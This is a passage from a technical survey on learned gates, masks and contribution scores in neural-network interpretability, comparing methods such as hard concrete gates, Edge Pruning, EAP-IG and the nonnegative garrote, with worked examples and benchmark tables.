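In practice the straight-through method works better than this suggests. Bengio and colleagues tested it in 2013 on a network for handwritten digits, with gates that turned hidden units on and off for each image. The method had a test error of 1.39 percent, the lowest of all those they tried, compared with 1.89 percent for the noisy but unbiased estimator. That was one small experiment, but straight-through gates remain a standard choice.

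### Concrete gates

Another remedy replaces the step with a smooth function that resembles it. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) and *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) present the same version. "Concrete" is short for "continuous relaxation of a discrete variable", and "Gumbel" refers to the random noise that the general method uses to choose among several options.

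With only two options, on and off, the method is simple. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, compute $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$, and add a trainable location $\log\alpha$. A random hard gate is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A concrete gate passes the sum through a sigmoid instead:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\alpha + \log\frac{u}{1-u}}{\beta}\right)$$

All the randomness comes from $u$, which does not depend on $\alpha$. For any given $u$, the gate therefore changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$, so ordinary gradient descent can train it. The temperature $\beta$ controls how closely the sigmoid resembles a step. At any temperature, rounding $s$ to 0 or 1 gives 1 with probability $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, the same as for the hard gate.

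Jang and colleagues explain that lowering the temperature makes the gates nearly hard but the gradients noisier. They usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. In one experiment, they trained a model to generate handwritten digits using 200 binary hidden variables, which were hard during evaluation. Its loss was 105.0 with concrete training and 116.0 with the straight-through estimator. A hybrid that used hard values in the forward pass and concrete ones in the backward pass had a loss of 111.5. In another experiment, where the model filled in the lower half of a digit, the three methods' losses were within one point of each other.

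Concrete gradients are correct on average for the loss of a network with fractional gates, but not for the loss of the network that will run once the gates are hard. Arora and Teuscher prefer them to straight-through gradients partly because they are unbiased, whereas Maddison and colleagues call them biased. Both are right, because they are referring to different losses.

### The hard concrete gate, with numbers

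A concrete gate gets close to 0 but never reaches it, so no unit is ever fully off during training. Louizos and colleagues fixed this by stretching the gate's range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and cutting off the excess:

$$\bar s = s\,(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar s))$$

They set the temperature $\beta$ to 2/3 and the stretch limits $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ to −0.1 and 1.1, so $\bar s = 1.2s - 0.1$. With a location of 0, five values of $u$ give these gates:

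| $u$ | Concrete gate $s$ | Stretched $\bar s$ | Hard concrete gate $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The gate is exactly 0 whenever $s$ is at most 1/12, which happens when $u$ is below about 0.168. By symmetry, it is exactly 1 when $u$ is above about 0.832. An undecided gate is thus off 17 percent of the time, fully on 17 percent of the time, and fractional the remaining 66 percent. As training moves the location away from 0, fractional values become rarer:

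| Location $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 (%) | Fractional (%) | Exactly 1 (%) | Probability of being open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80.2 | 18.8 | 1.0 | 0.198 |
| 0 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 16.8 | 0.832 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 80.2 | 0.990 |

The last column supplies the trainable version of the L0 penalty, because the probability that a gate is open is a smooth function of its location:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) = \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.60)$$

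The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities. For three gates at the locations in the table, it is 0.198 + 0.832 + 0.990 = 2.02. Lowering any location reduces the sum a little, so gradient descent can minimize it along with the rest of the loss.

Unlike L1, which pushes equally hard on every nonzero gate, this penalty barely affects a gate that is almost certainly open. Its slope falls from about 0.14 at a location of 0 to 0.01 at a location of 3.

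The penalty treats a gate of 0.033 as open, just like a gate of 1, so a gate's probability of being open differs from its average value. At a location of 0, the probability is 0.83 and the average is 0.5. *ConSA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) equates the two in its formulas. It uses hard concrete gates to decide which attention heads in a language model can see all the preceding text and which see only a window of recent words. Training holds the expected share of open gates to a target, and then every gate with a location above 0 is set to 1 and the rest to 0. With half the heads limited to the window, the best version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.06 on eleven benchmarks, compared with 47.83 with no limits. The weights were trained along with the gates, and then for another 100 billion tokens (word pieces), so the mask shows what the retrained model can do without, not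 what the original used.

Hard concrete gates can still be fractional after training. At that point, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and set each gate to $1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha) - 0.1$, cut off at 0 and 1. The result is fractional whenever the location $\log\alpha$ is between about −2.4 and 2.4. Anyone who needs a strictly binary mask still has to round those gates and accept any resulting rounding gap.

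### Edge Pruning

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses hard concrete gates to search for circuits in language models. Each attention head or MLP block in a transformer takes the sum of earlier components' outputs as its input. Edge Pruning puts a gate on every term of that sum, so the units are connections between components. When a gate is 0, the connection carries the value it would have on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with a different name.

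Training compares the circuit's word probabilities with the full model's. An additional term pushes the share of removed connections toward a target that rises during training. At the end, the method averages all the gates to get the share of connections to keep, then looks for the cut-off that keeps exactly that share. The cut-off usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with two methods that don't learn gates. ACDC tests connections by removing them one at a time, and EAP estimates the effect of each removal from gradients. The task was to complete sentences with the right one of two names. Every method used 200 examples and kept about 3.4 percent of the connections. Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence from the full model of 0.25, where 0 means identical word probabilities. ACDC's had 0.92 and EAP's 3.47, both worse than the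 0.69 for choosing between the two names at random. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC more than five hours, and EAP 21 seconds. This is good evidence for optimizing the whole set of connections together, but it doesn't show whether soft or hard gates are better, because all three circuits were binary.

A binary mask can also be checked against a known answer. Bhaskar and colleagues did this with Tracr, which turns a short program into a small transformer whose correct circuit is known. Edge Pruning found exactly the right connections for both programs they tried, although the networks had only two and three layers.

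They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. It had to evaluate logical expressions such as "(True and False) or True", either from an instruction alone or after three solved examples. They trained one mask for each kind of prompt:

| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy, instruction only (%) | Accuracy, solved examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
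| Circuit for instructions | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Circuit for examples | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| In both circuits | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 |

Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one connection on average, so an overlap of 653 strongly suggests that the model uses much of the same machinery for both prompts. Soft gates would have needed a cut-off to give such a count. However, the accuracies slightly overstate how faithful the circuits are. Each circuit matched the full model's answer on only 90 or 91 percent of its own prompts, so some of its correct answers were ones the full model got wrong.

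Bhaskar and colleagues also removed single connections from four GPT-2 circuits and from the full model. Connections that mattered to the model always mattered to the circuit. Some others mattered only to the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backups that the mask had removed. The circuits also varied somewhat with the random starting point. A list of a thousand connections also doesn't explain what they do, and in CodeLlama the team could suggest a function for only a small group of heads.

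### Head masks in 2026

Recent studies of attention heads often use the straight-through estimator. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* examines whether models can detect tampering with their own activations. The researchers add a concept's activation pattern at one of ten positions in a prompt, without changing the text. The model must name the position, or answer "none" if nothing was added.

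The study trains a mask that selects exactly 32 heads from the middle layers, so training needs no penalty on the number of heads. The selected heads then get the outputs they would have had without tampering, while the rest of the model still runs on the altered activations. If these heads are needed for reporting, the model should answer "none" more often.

| Model | Share of heads selected (%) | "None" with tampering (%) | Same, after resetting the 32 heads (%) | "None" without tampering (%) |
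|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8 | 37.7 | 81.5 | 89.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.1 | 25.3 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.2 | 23.8 | 80.7 | 87.8 |

Resetting about 3 or 4 percent of the heads thus removes most of the effect of tampering on whether the model reports anything. The researchers chose 32 heads, the smallest number they tried at which the learned masks clearly outperformed random heads from the same layers in all three models.

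They trained a second mask for the opposite intervention, which gives 32 heads in an untouched run the outputs they would have had with tampering. In Qwen, this raised the rate of reported positions from 10.6 to 41.8 percent, compared with 62.3 percent when the tampering affected the whole model. The two masks shared 16 to 18 heads, depending on the model, compared with the five to eight expected by chance. Nearly half of the heads in each mask therefore depend on the direction of the test.

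Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, learned masks to find heads that a model doesn't need for predicting ordinary text, then tested whether removing them stops the model from reproducing its training data. Every gate starts on. The loss adds a small penalty for each head left on to any increase in prediction error over the full model. They keep the best mask seen during training instead of the last one, which is sensible because straight-through gates can flip back and forth.

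The mask kept 471 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, an early model, and set the rest to zero. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A sequence counts as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32.

| Heads on | Perplexity on WikiText | Memorized sequences |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| 471, learned mask | 9.16 | 473 |
| 471, chosen at random | 146.82 | 330 |

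The learned mask suppressed 91.5 percent of the memorized sequences and improved prediction on WikiText, the benchmark used to train it. Random removal suppressed slightly more, but only by ruining the model. The learned mask therefore identifies heads that the model can lose without getting worse at WikiText, not heads dedicated to memorization, although many memorized sequences disappear along with them. A mask trained on another benchmark, LAMBADA, kept a different set of 642 heads and still cut the number of memorized sequences to 1,133, which Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro take as a sign that memorization is spread across many heads.

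The random comparison for GPT-2-XL may be unreliable. The paper reports identical memorization counts for removing 729 and 558 random heads, so at least one set of counts is probably a mistake. In two larger Pythia models, the learned WikiText masks did better than random removal on both measures. They left 2,875 and 3,500 of 20,000 memorized sequences, compared with 4,326 and 4,751 after random removal, so the choice of heads made some difference to memorization too in those models.

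## The case for measuring contributions instead of learning gates

All the learned gates described so far come from a search for a small part of the network that still gives the right output. Khakzar and colleagues argued in 2021 that such a search can succeed and still miss the units the original network used. They recommended measuring how much each neuron contributes to the output while the whole network is running, and keeping the neurons that contribute most.

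### How removing one neuron can wake another

Suppose neurons A and B have activations of 2 and 3 for some image, and they feed two neurons in the next layer:

$$C = \text{ReLU}(2B) = 6, \qquad D = \text{ReLU}(3A - 3B) = \text{ReLU}(-3) = 0$$

The output is C + D = 6, and all of it comes from B, through C. D is 0 because B suppresses it, and A has no effect because it feeds only D. If a mask removes B, C drops to 0, but D is no longer suppressed and rises to 6, so the output stays the same.

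| Neurons kept | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B and C | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A and D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

B and C produced the entire output in the original network, while A and D contributed nothing. But both pairs are the same size and reproduce the output exactly, so a search for the smallest faithful mask may return either one. A necessity test doesn't help, because switching off B and C in the full network also activates D, and the output is still 6.

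Khakzar and colleagues consider a pathway like A and D an artifact. They reason that an active neuron in a ReLU network indicates that the image contains some feature, and a dead one indicates that the feature is missing. A pathway through formerly dead neurons therefore represents features the image doesn't have.

To show how bad this can get, they wrote a pruning algorithm that goes wrong on purpose:

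1. Multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and take the absolute value as the neuron's score.
2. Remove the neurons with the lowest scores, but skip any neuron whose score is exactly zero.
3. Recompute the activations and scores, and repeat until only the desired share of neurons is left.

The sabotage is in step 2. Dead neurons score zero, so an ordinary pruning algorithm would remove them first. This one keeps them and removes weak active neurons instead, which gives the dead neurons many chances to become active and take over.

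Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10 percent of the neurons. About 69 percent of the kept neurons had been dead in the original network, compared with about 8 percent for Distillation Guided Routing with all gates starting at 1.

The 69 percent figure proves that the objective allows bad solutions, but nobody would use that algorithm in practice. The 8 percent figure is more relevant to learned gates as people use them, although it doesn't quite describe the 2018 method, because Wang and colleagues put one gate on each channel while Khakzar and colleagues put one on every neuron. A channel in the first layers of VGG-16 contains about 50,000 neurons, one for each position in the image, and the channel is dead only if all of them are. The original routing paths therefore probably contain a smaller share of dead units.

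### Why the starting value matters

Let $\Phi$ be the network's output. When every gate is 1, the slope of the output with respect to the gate on neuron $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial g_j} = a_j\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j},$$

which is the neuron's activation times its gradient. The early steps of a search that starts at 1 therefore depend on what each neuron contributes in the original network. The gate on a dead neuron multiplies zero, so it has no slope, and only the penalty moves it. It keeps falling unless some other change wakes the neuron.

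Gates that start at random values between 0 and 1 halve the neurons' signals on average in every layer, so the search begins in a network that already has a different set of dead neurons. This fits Khakzar and colleagues' finding that the neurons selected by gates starting at 1 overlapped considerably with those selected by contribution, while the neurons selected by gates starting at random values did not.

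An earlier method shows how close the two approaches can be. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to find the channels responsible when a slightly altered photograph fools a classifier. They defined a gate between 0 and 1 for each channel, but fitting the gates step by step took too long. Instead they computed the gradient once, in the full network, and assumed that the output would change in proportion to the gates. For each layer, the problem then becomes

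$$\min_{0 \le z_j \le 1}\; \Big(\sum_j (1-z_j)\,q_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the gate on channel $j$ and $q_j$ is the channel's activation times gradient, summed over positions. If the $q_j$ add up to a positive number, each gate in the solution is proportional to $q_j$, cut off at 0 and 1. Fitting gates in this way is the same as ranking channels by contribution. Learned gates give a different ranking only when the search moves away from the original network and recomputes the gradients there, which is also how it can wake dead neurons.

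Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to rank channels by activation alone. In a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball, the most active channel detected balls. Their method left that channel out and selected channels for the dog's ears and head.

### Two contribution scores

Khakzar and colleagues propose two scores. The simpler one is the score from their bad algorithm, without the sabotage:

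$$c_j = \left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

The score estimates how much the output would change if a neuron's activation were set to zero, assuming the output's slope with respect to that activation stays constant between its current value and zero. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the score for every neuron.

The assumption fails where the output has leveled off. Take an output of $5 - \text{ReLU}(5-a)$, which rises with $a$ until $a$ reaches 5 and is flat after that. At $a = 8$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero, but setting $a$ to 0 would lower the output from 5 to 0. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope while the activations $\mathbf a$ of the whole layer rise from zero to their actual values:

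$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha\,\mathbf a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here, the slope is 1 for the first five eighths of the way and 0 for the rest, so the score is 8 × 5/8 = 5. Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps. The scores in a layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with that layer at zero. They are therefore on the same scale in every layer, so one ranking can cover the whole network.

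Both formulas multiply by the activation, so a dead neuron always scores zero. Khakzar and colleagues prove that its Shapley value is also zero. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in output when it joins a group of other neurons, taken over all possible groups in its layer. Leaving a neuron out of a group sets its activation to zero, and a dead neuron's activation is already zero, so adding it doesn't change the output of any group.

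The two scores are presented as low-compute approximations of the effect of removing a neuron and of its Shapley value. In the example with A to D, however, the approximations work better than the exact quantities. Both scores give 6 to B and 0 to A. Removing B leaves the output unchanged because D becomes active, so B's exact effect is 0. The exact Shapley values of A and B are 3 each, because either neuron alone can produce an output of 6 and adding the other makes no difference. The simple score avoids the problem by leaving the network unchanged. Integrated gradients avoids it by scaling A and B down together, which keeps D suppressed.

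The rule that dead neurons contribute nothing also depends on using zero as the replacement value. Suppose a neuron fires for cats and is silent for a photograph of a dog. Its silence may be one reason the network answers "dog". The neuron's score is zero if its value is replaced with zero, but can be large if its value is replaced with the one it has for a photograph of a cat.

The scores are soft, but they don't multiply anything in the network. Khakzar and colleagues rank the neurons by score and keep every one above a cut-off, so the final pathway is hard, like a binary mask.

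### What the selected pathways show

To see which pixels a pathway responds to, Khakzar and colleagues freeze every neuron outside it at its original activation and compute the gradient through the remaining neurons. They call the result the pathway gradient. They prove that the partly frozen network is locally linear, meaning that its gradient is constant in some region around the image. The slope of a ReLU network changes only where some neuron's weighted sum $z_j$ crosses zero, and the distance to the nearest such crossing is

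$$\min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j \rVert}.$$

Every neuron in the pathway has a positive activation, so none of their sums is zero and the distance is greater than zero.

This guarantee is weak because it leaves the size of the region unspecified, and by the same formula an ordinary ReLU network is locally linear at any image for which no neuron's sum is exactly zero. The proof also works for any set of active neurons, even a random one. Because the other neurons stay frozen at their original values, the output for the image is correct whichever neurons are in the pathway. The construction therefore can't test whether the pathway is sufficient.

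The images that Khakzar and colleagues generated from the selected neurons are better evidence. When they kept 2 percent of the neurons for a photograph of figs, either contribution score produced an image with figs and little else from the photograph. In the bird photograph, the top neuron by contribution responded to the bird's eye. Gates starting at 1 found the feathers instead, and the eye is not obviously a better choice.

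They also tested the heat maps by removing the pixels that each map ranks highest, retraining the classifier on the damaged images and measuring its accuracy. If the classifier learns from those pixels, accuracy should fall. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against pixels removed, so lower is better.

| Heat map | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap (bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
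| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, activation times gradient | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 |

Measuring contributions at the neurons worked much better than measuring them at the pixels, and about as well as GradCAM. Khakzar and colleagues take this to confirm that the selected neurons correspond to important features. But they left out heat maps based on learned gates, which they considered senseless, so the test doesn't show that learned gates would have done worse.

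### How gate learners can reply

The same paper contains some of the best evidence for learned gates. When the gates started at 1, more than 90% of the selected neurons were active in the original network, and the selection resembled the one integrated gradients produced. This suggests a problem with how far the search moves from the original network, which researchers can limit.

One remedy is to fix the gates of all dead neurons at 0 from the beginning. In the example, that rules out D and leaves B and C as the only pair that reproduces the output. It would not prevent every artifact, because an active neuron like A can also gain new influence, but it would reduce the 8 percent to zero with almost no extra computation.

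Another argument for learning gates is that a contribution score evaluates each neuron with the rest of the network intact, so the highest-scoring neurons may not work well together once the others are removed. A gate search tests the whole selection at every step, so it should have an advantage when the goal is a small subnetwork that runs by itself. Recent experiments on language models allow a direct comparison.

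### Learned masks and contribution scores in language models

The outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks are almost never exactly zero, so the dead-neuron objection itself doesn't apply to them. The broader worry still applies, because optimizing a mask might select a route that the model doesn't normally use.

Contribution scores for language models usually compare two inputs, such as the same sentence with different names. Li and Subramani give the formula for a component with activation $a$ as

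$$\hat c = \big(a(x') - a(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the changed one, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. If $a(x')$ is zero, this is activation times gradient with the sign reversed. With any other value, even a neuron that is silent on the original input can have a nonzero score.

EAP, the gradient method in the earlier comparison with Edge Pruning, applies this idea to connections. It has the same weakness as the simple score for image classifiers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that a single gradient underestimates a connection's effect where the loss is locally flat, even if the connection is important. EAP-IG fixes this with integrated gradients. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) groups these attribution methods separately from methods that learn masks by optimization.

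The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares both groups under the same conditions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measured a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the changed input. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the changed input, and the empty circuit has nothing left from the original. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's preference, and 1 means that it matches the full model. They tested each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the connections, and averaged the distance from 1 over the whole range.

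The learned mask in the benchmark is Uniform Gradient Sampling, a method by Li and Janson that uses soft gates during training. It needs too much memory for the larger models, so the results below are for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters. The last column comes from a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, and it gives the probability that a connection in that circuit ranks above one outside it. Higher is better in that column, and lower is better in the others.

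| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

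The learned mask does about as well as EAP-IG on the names task but clearly worse on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few for fitting a gate to every connection. When the circuit is known, the mask scores between the two versions of EAP-IG. That comparison is the closest the benchmark comes to testing whether a method finds what a model uses, and it provides no evidence that learning a mask is worse than measuring contributions.

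The poor results for replacing connections one at a time are surprising, because that method measures each effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together. If the second explanation is right, the learned mask should have an advantage because it accounts for many connections at once, but it didn't get the best results either.

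These averages are a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2 percent of the connections and everything with 5 percent or more would score about 0.035, hardly worse than most of the GPT-2 column. Bhaskar and colleagues found Edge Pruning far more faithful than EAP at 3.4 percent of the connections, a difference the benchmark could easily miss. The replacement value can affect the score more than the method does. On the names task in GPT-2 small, EAP's score worsened from 0.03 to 0.29 when it used average values instead of values from the changed input, partly because the final test always uses the changed input.

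*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library, also compares a learned soft mask with attribution scores on the names task in GPT-2 small. With the removed units set to values from a contrasting input, the mask recovered 49 percent of the behavior, while EAP and EAP-IG both recovered 100 percent. With those units set to zero, the mask recovered 71 percent, EAP 88 percent and EAP-IG 70 percent. The mask's training never uses contrasting inputs, which may explain its low score in the first test. The mask's top 15 components included 5 of the 15 heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand, while the top 15 for EAP and EAP-IG each included 9. The comparison was a single run with circuits that kept about 70 percent of the units, and Seth and colleagues don't offer it as a general ranking.

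Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. One team set the starting values of Edge Pruning's gates from EAP-IG scores, so the search began near the measured contributions. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the resulting mask scored 0.07. Averaging the mask with three kinds of attribution score lowered the result to 0.04, slightly better than the 0.05 of the best attribution score alone.

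Another team in the competition found that some connections had positive EAP-IG scores on some samples of a task and negative ones on others. It filtered out these unstable connections and changed how it selected the rest. This matched or slightly beat the usual selection on most tasks, but it scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for the two versions of EAP-IG. Measured contributions depend on the examples, so they are evidently not a fixed property of the model either.

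### Neurons close to the threshold

Khakzar and colleagues treat neurons with weighted sums of −0.1 and −10 the same, because ReLU turns both sums into zero. A slight change to the image could activate the first neuron but not the second. The excitation pullback, a softened gradient that Satkiewicz proposed in 2025, distinguishes between them in the backward pass.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, an expanded version of that paper, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) derive the soft gate from small variations in the image. If a neuron's sum is normally distributed around $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, its hard gate is open with probability $F(z/\sigma)$, where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The soft gate is this probability. They warn that multiplying the gates along a path gives the expected gradient only if neurons vary independently, which is less plausible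 in transformers.

They also took measurements on 1,000 ImageNet images, where earlier evidence had relied on pictures. They replaced ordinary gradients with softened ones in four heat-map methods and compared the results on five measures. For the two ReLU networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, softening helped in 33 of 40 comparisons. One measure, infidelity, is the error in using a heat map to predict how the class score changes as parts of the image change. Softening plain gradients on ResNet-50 reduced it from 83.3 to 6.0. Results were more mixed on measures that correlate a heat map's values with changes in the score. All the experiments used image classifiers, and they ranked pixels, not neurons.

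With a $\sigma$ of 0.6, the soft gate is 0.57 for a sum of 0.1 and 0.43 for a sum of −0.1, while ReLU's own gate is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. For a sum of −2, the soft gate is only 0.0004. Both gates therefore give almost no weight to a neuron well below its threshold, and the choice between them matters mainly for neurons that a small change in the image could switch on or off.

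## What the size of a coefficient tells us

The value of a unit's gate depends on the penalty and on the other units as well as on the unit itself, as we can check by hand in a network with only one or two units. A unit with a gate of 0.44 therefore does not necessarily matter about half as much as a unit with a gate of 0.95.

### One unit

Suppose a network's output is the sum of its units' contributions, and one unit contributes $c$. Lowering its gate from 1 to $g$ takes $c(1-g)$ away from the output. If the mismatch is half the squared error and the L1 penalty has weight $\gamma$, training minimizes

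$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2(1-g)^2 + \gamma g.$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $g$ is $\gamma - c^2(1-g)$, which is zero at $g = 1-\gamma/c^2$. Since the gate can't be negative, its best value is

$$g = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\gamma}{c^2}\right).$$

With a penalty weight of 0.05, as in Distillation Guided Routing, a contribution of 1 gives a gate of 0.95, while 0.3 gives 0.44 and 0.2 gives 0. Other penalty weights give quite different gates for the same units:

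| Contribution | Gate, weight 0.01 | Gate, weight 0.05 | Gate, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.998 |

For a unit that acts alone, a larger gate means a larger contribution, but the two are not proportional. The unit that contributes 0.3 has a gate 47 percent as large as the unit that contributes 1, and the unit that contributes 10 has almost the same gate as the unit that contributes 1. Only units not far above the cut-off, $\sqrt{\gamma}$ or about 0.22 here, have clearly intermediate gates. The gate also doesn't show the direction of the contribution, because the formula squares $c$, so a unit that lowers the output by 1 has the same gate, 0.95, as one that raises it by 1.

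Statisticians have known this formula since the 1990s. Breiman (1995), in *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, multiplied each coefficient of a linear regression by a non-negative factor and limited the sum of the factors, which has the same effect as an L1 penalty on gates. For predictors that don't overlap, Breiman derived the same expression, with the square of a threshold in place of $\gamma$. Kipruto and Sauerbrei (2022), in *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates*, point out that the method shrinks small coefficients severely and large ones hardly at all. They consider this an advantage because they want accurate coefficients, but it makes the factors less useful as a measure of importance, since all the important predictors end up with factors close to 1.

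Distillation Guided Routing measures mismatch with cross-entropy instead of squared error, so its gates also depend on how confident the network is. Take a network with two classes and a unit that adds 3 to the log-odds of the predicted class (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities). With a penalty weight of 0.05, these are the best gates:

| Confidence of the full network (%) | Best gate | Confidence with that gate (%) |
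|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.94 | 88.3 |
| 99 | 0.67 | 97.3 |
| 99.9 | 0.04 | 98.2 |

The unit makes the same contribution in all three cases, and gating always lowers the network's confidence by 1.7 percentage points. But a very confident network can lose nearly all of the unit's contribution before its confidence drops that far. One image may therefore have smaller gates than another just because the network was more confident about it before gating.

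The absolute size of a gate can be meaningless. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses soft gates to adjust how much each attention head attends to trusted and untrusted text. Only the differences between gates affect the output, because the model rescales its attention weights to add up to 1.

### Two units that can replace each other

Now suppose that two units contribute 1 and 0.9, and the output is their sum, 1.9. Training minimizes

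$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1.9 - g_1 - 0.9\,g_2)^2 + 0.05\,(g_1+g_2).$$

Raising $g_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising $g_2$ by 0.1 adds only 0.09 for the same penalty. If the gates have no upper limit, the best solution is therefore to amplify the larger unit and not use the other, with $g_1 = 1.85$ and $g_2 = 0$.

In the full network, the smaller unit supplies 47 percent of the output, and removing it would reduce the output from 1.9 to 1. A measured contribution score would give the two units 1 and 0.9. The smaller unit's gate of 0 therefore means only that another unit can replace it. The larger unit has a gate of 1.85 because it also makes up for the smaller unit's missing output, not because it is nearly twice as important as a unit with a gate of 1.

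If gates can't exceed 1, the larger unit can't also supply the smaller one's contribution. Its gate stays at 1, and the smaller unit has to supply the missing 0.9, so the one-unit formula gives the smaller unit a gate of $1 - 0.05/0.81$, or about 0.94. Both units now appear in the result, in the right order. This is a good reason to prefer Nam and colleagues' range of 0 to 1 over Wang and colleagues' range of 0 to 10.

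An upper limit doesn't solve the problem when contributions cancel. Suppose three units contribute 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Each of the last two would have a gate of 0.8 by itself, but together they add nothing. The best gates for the three units are therefore 0.95, 0 and 0, even though removing either of the last two from the full network would change the output by 0.5.

These are the best possible gates, and training may stop long before reaching them. With the learning rate, momentum and thirty updates of Distillation Guided Routing, the two gates in the 1.9 example start at 1 and reach only about 1.03 and 0.92. The smaller unit's gate would need more than 350 updates to reach 0. Squared error is only a rough stand-in for the method's real objective, but the example suggests that stopping early keeps the gates closer to the measured contributions. Doubling the number of updates may therefore give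 different coefficients for the same network and image.

If two units contribute exactly the same amount, the best solution isn't unique. With contributions of 1 and 1, every pair of non-negative gates that adds up to 1.95 has the same loss, whether the gates are 1.95 and 0 or both 0.975. The starting values then determine how the gates divide the total.

Highly correlated predictors also cause problems in regression. Kipruto and Sauerbrei warn that the original garrote works poorly with them because the least-squares coefficients it multiplies vary widely from sample to sample. They recommend starting from more stable estimates. Someone explaining a trained network can't replace the weights this way, because the weights are what needs explaining. But the weights are fixed, so they don't add this instability, and only the trade-off between gates remains.

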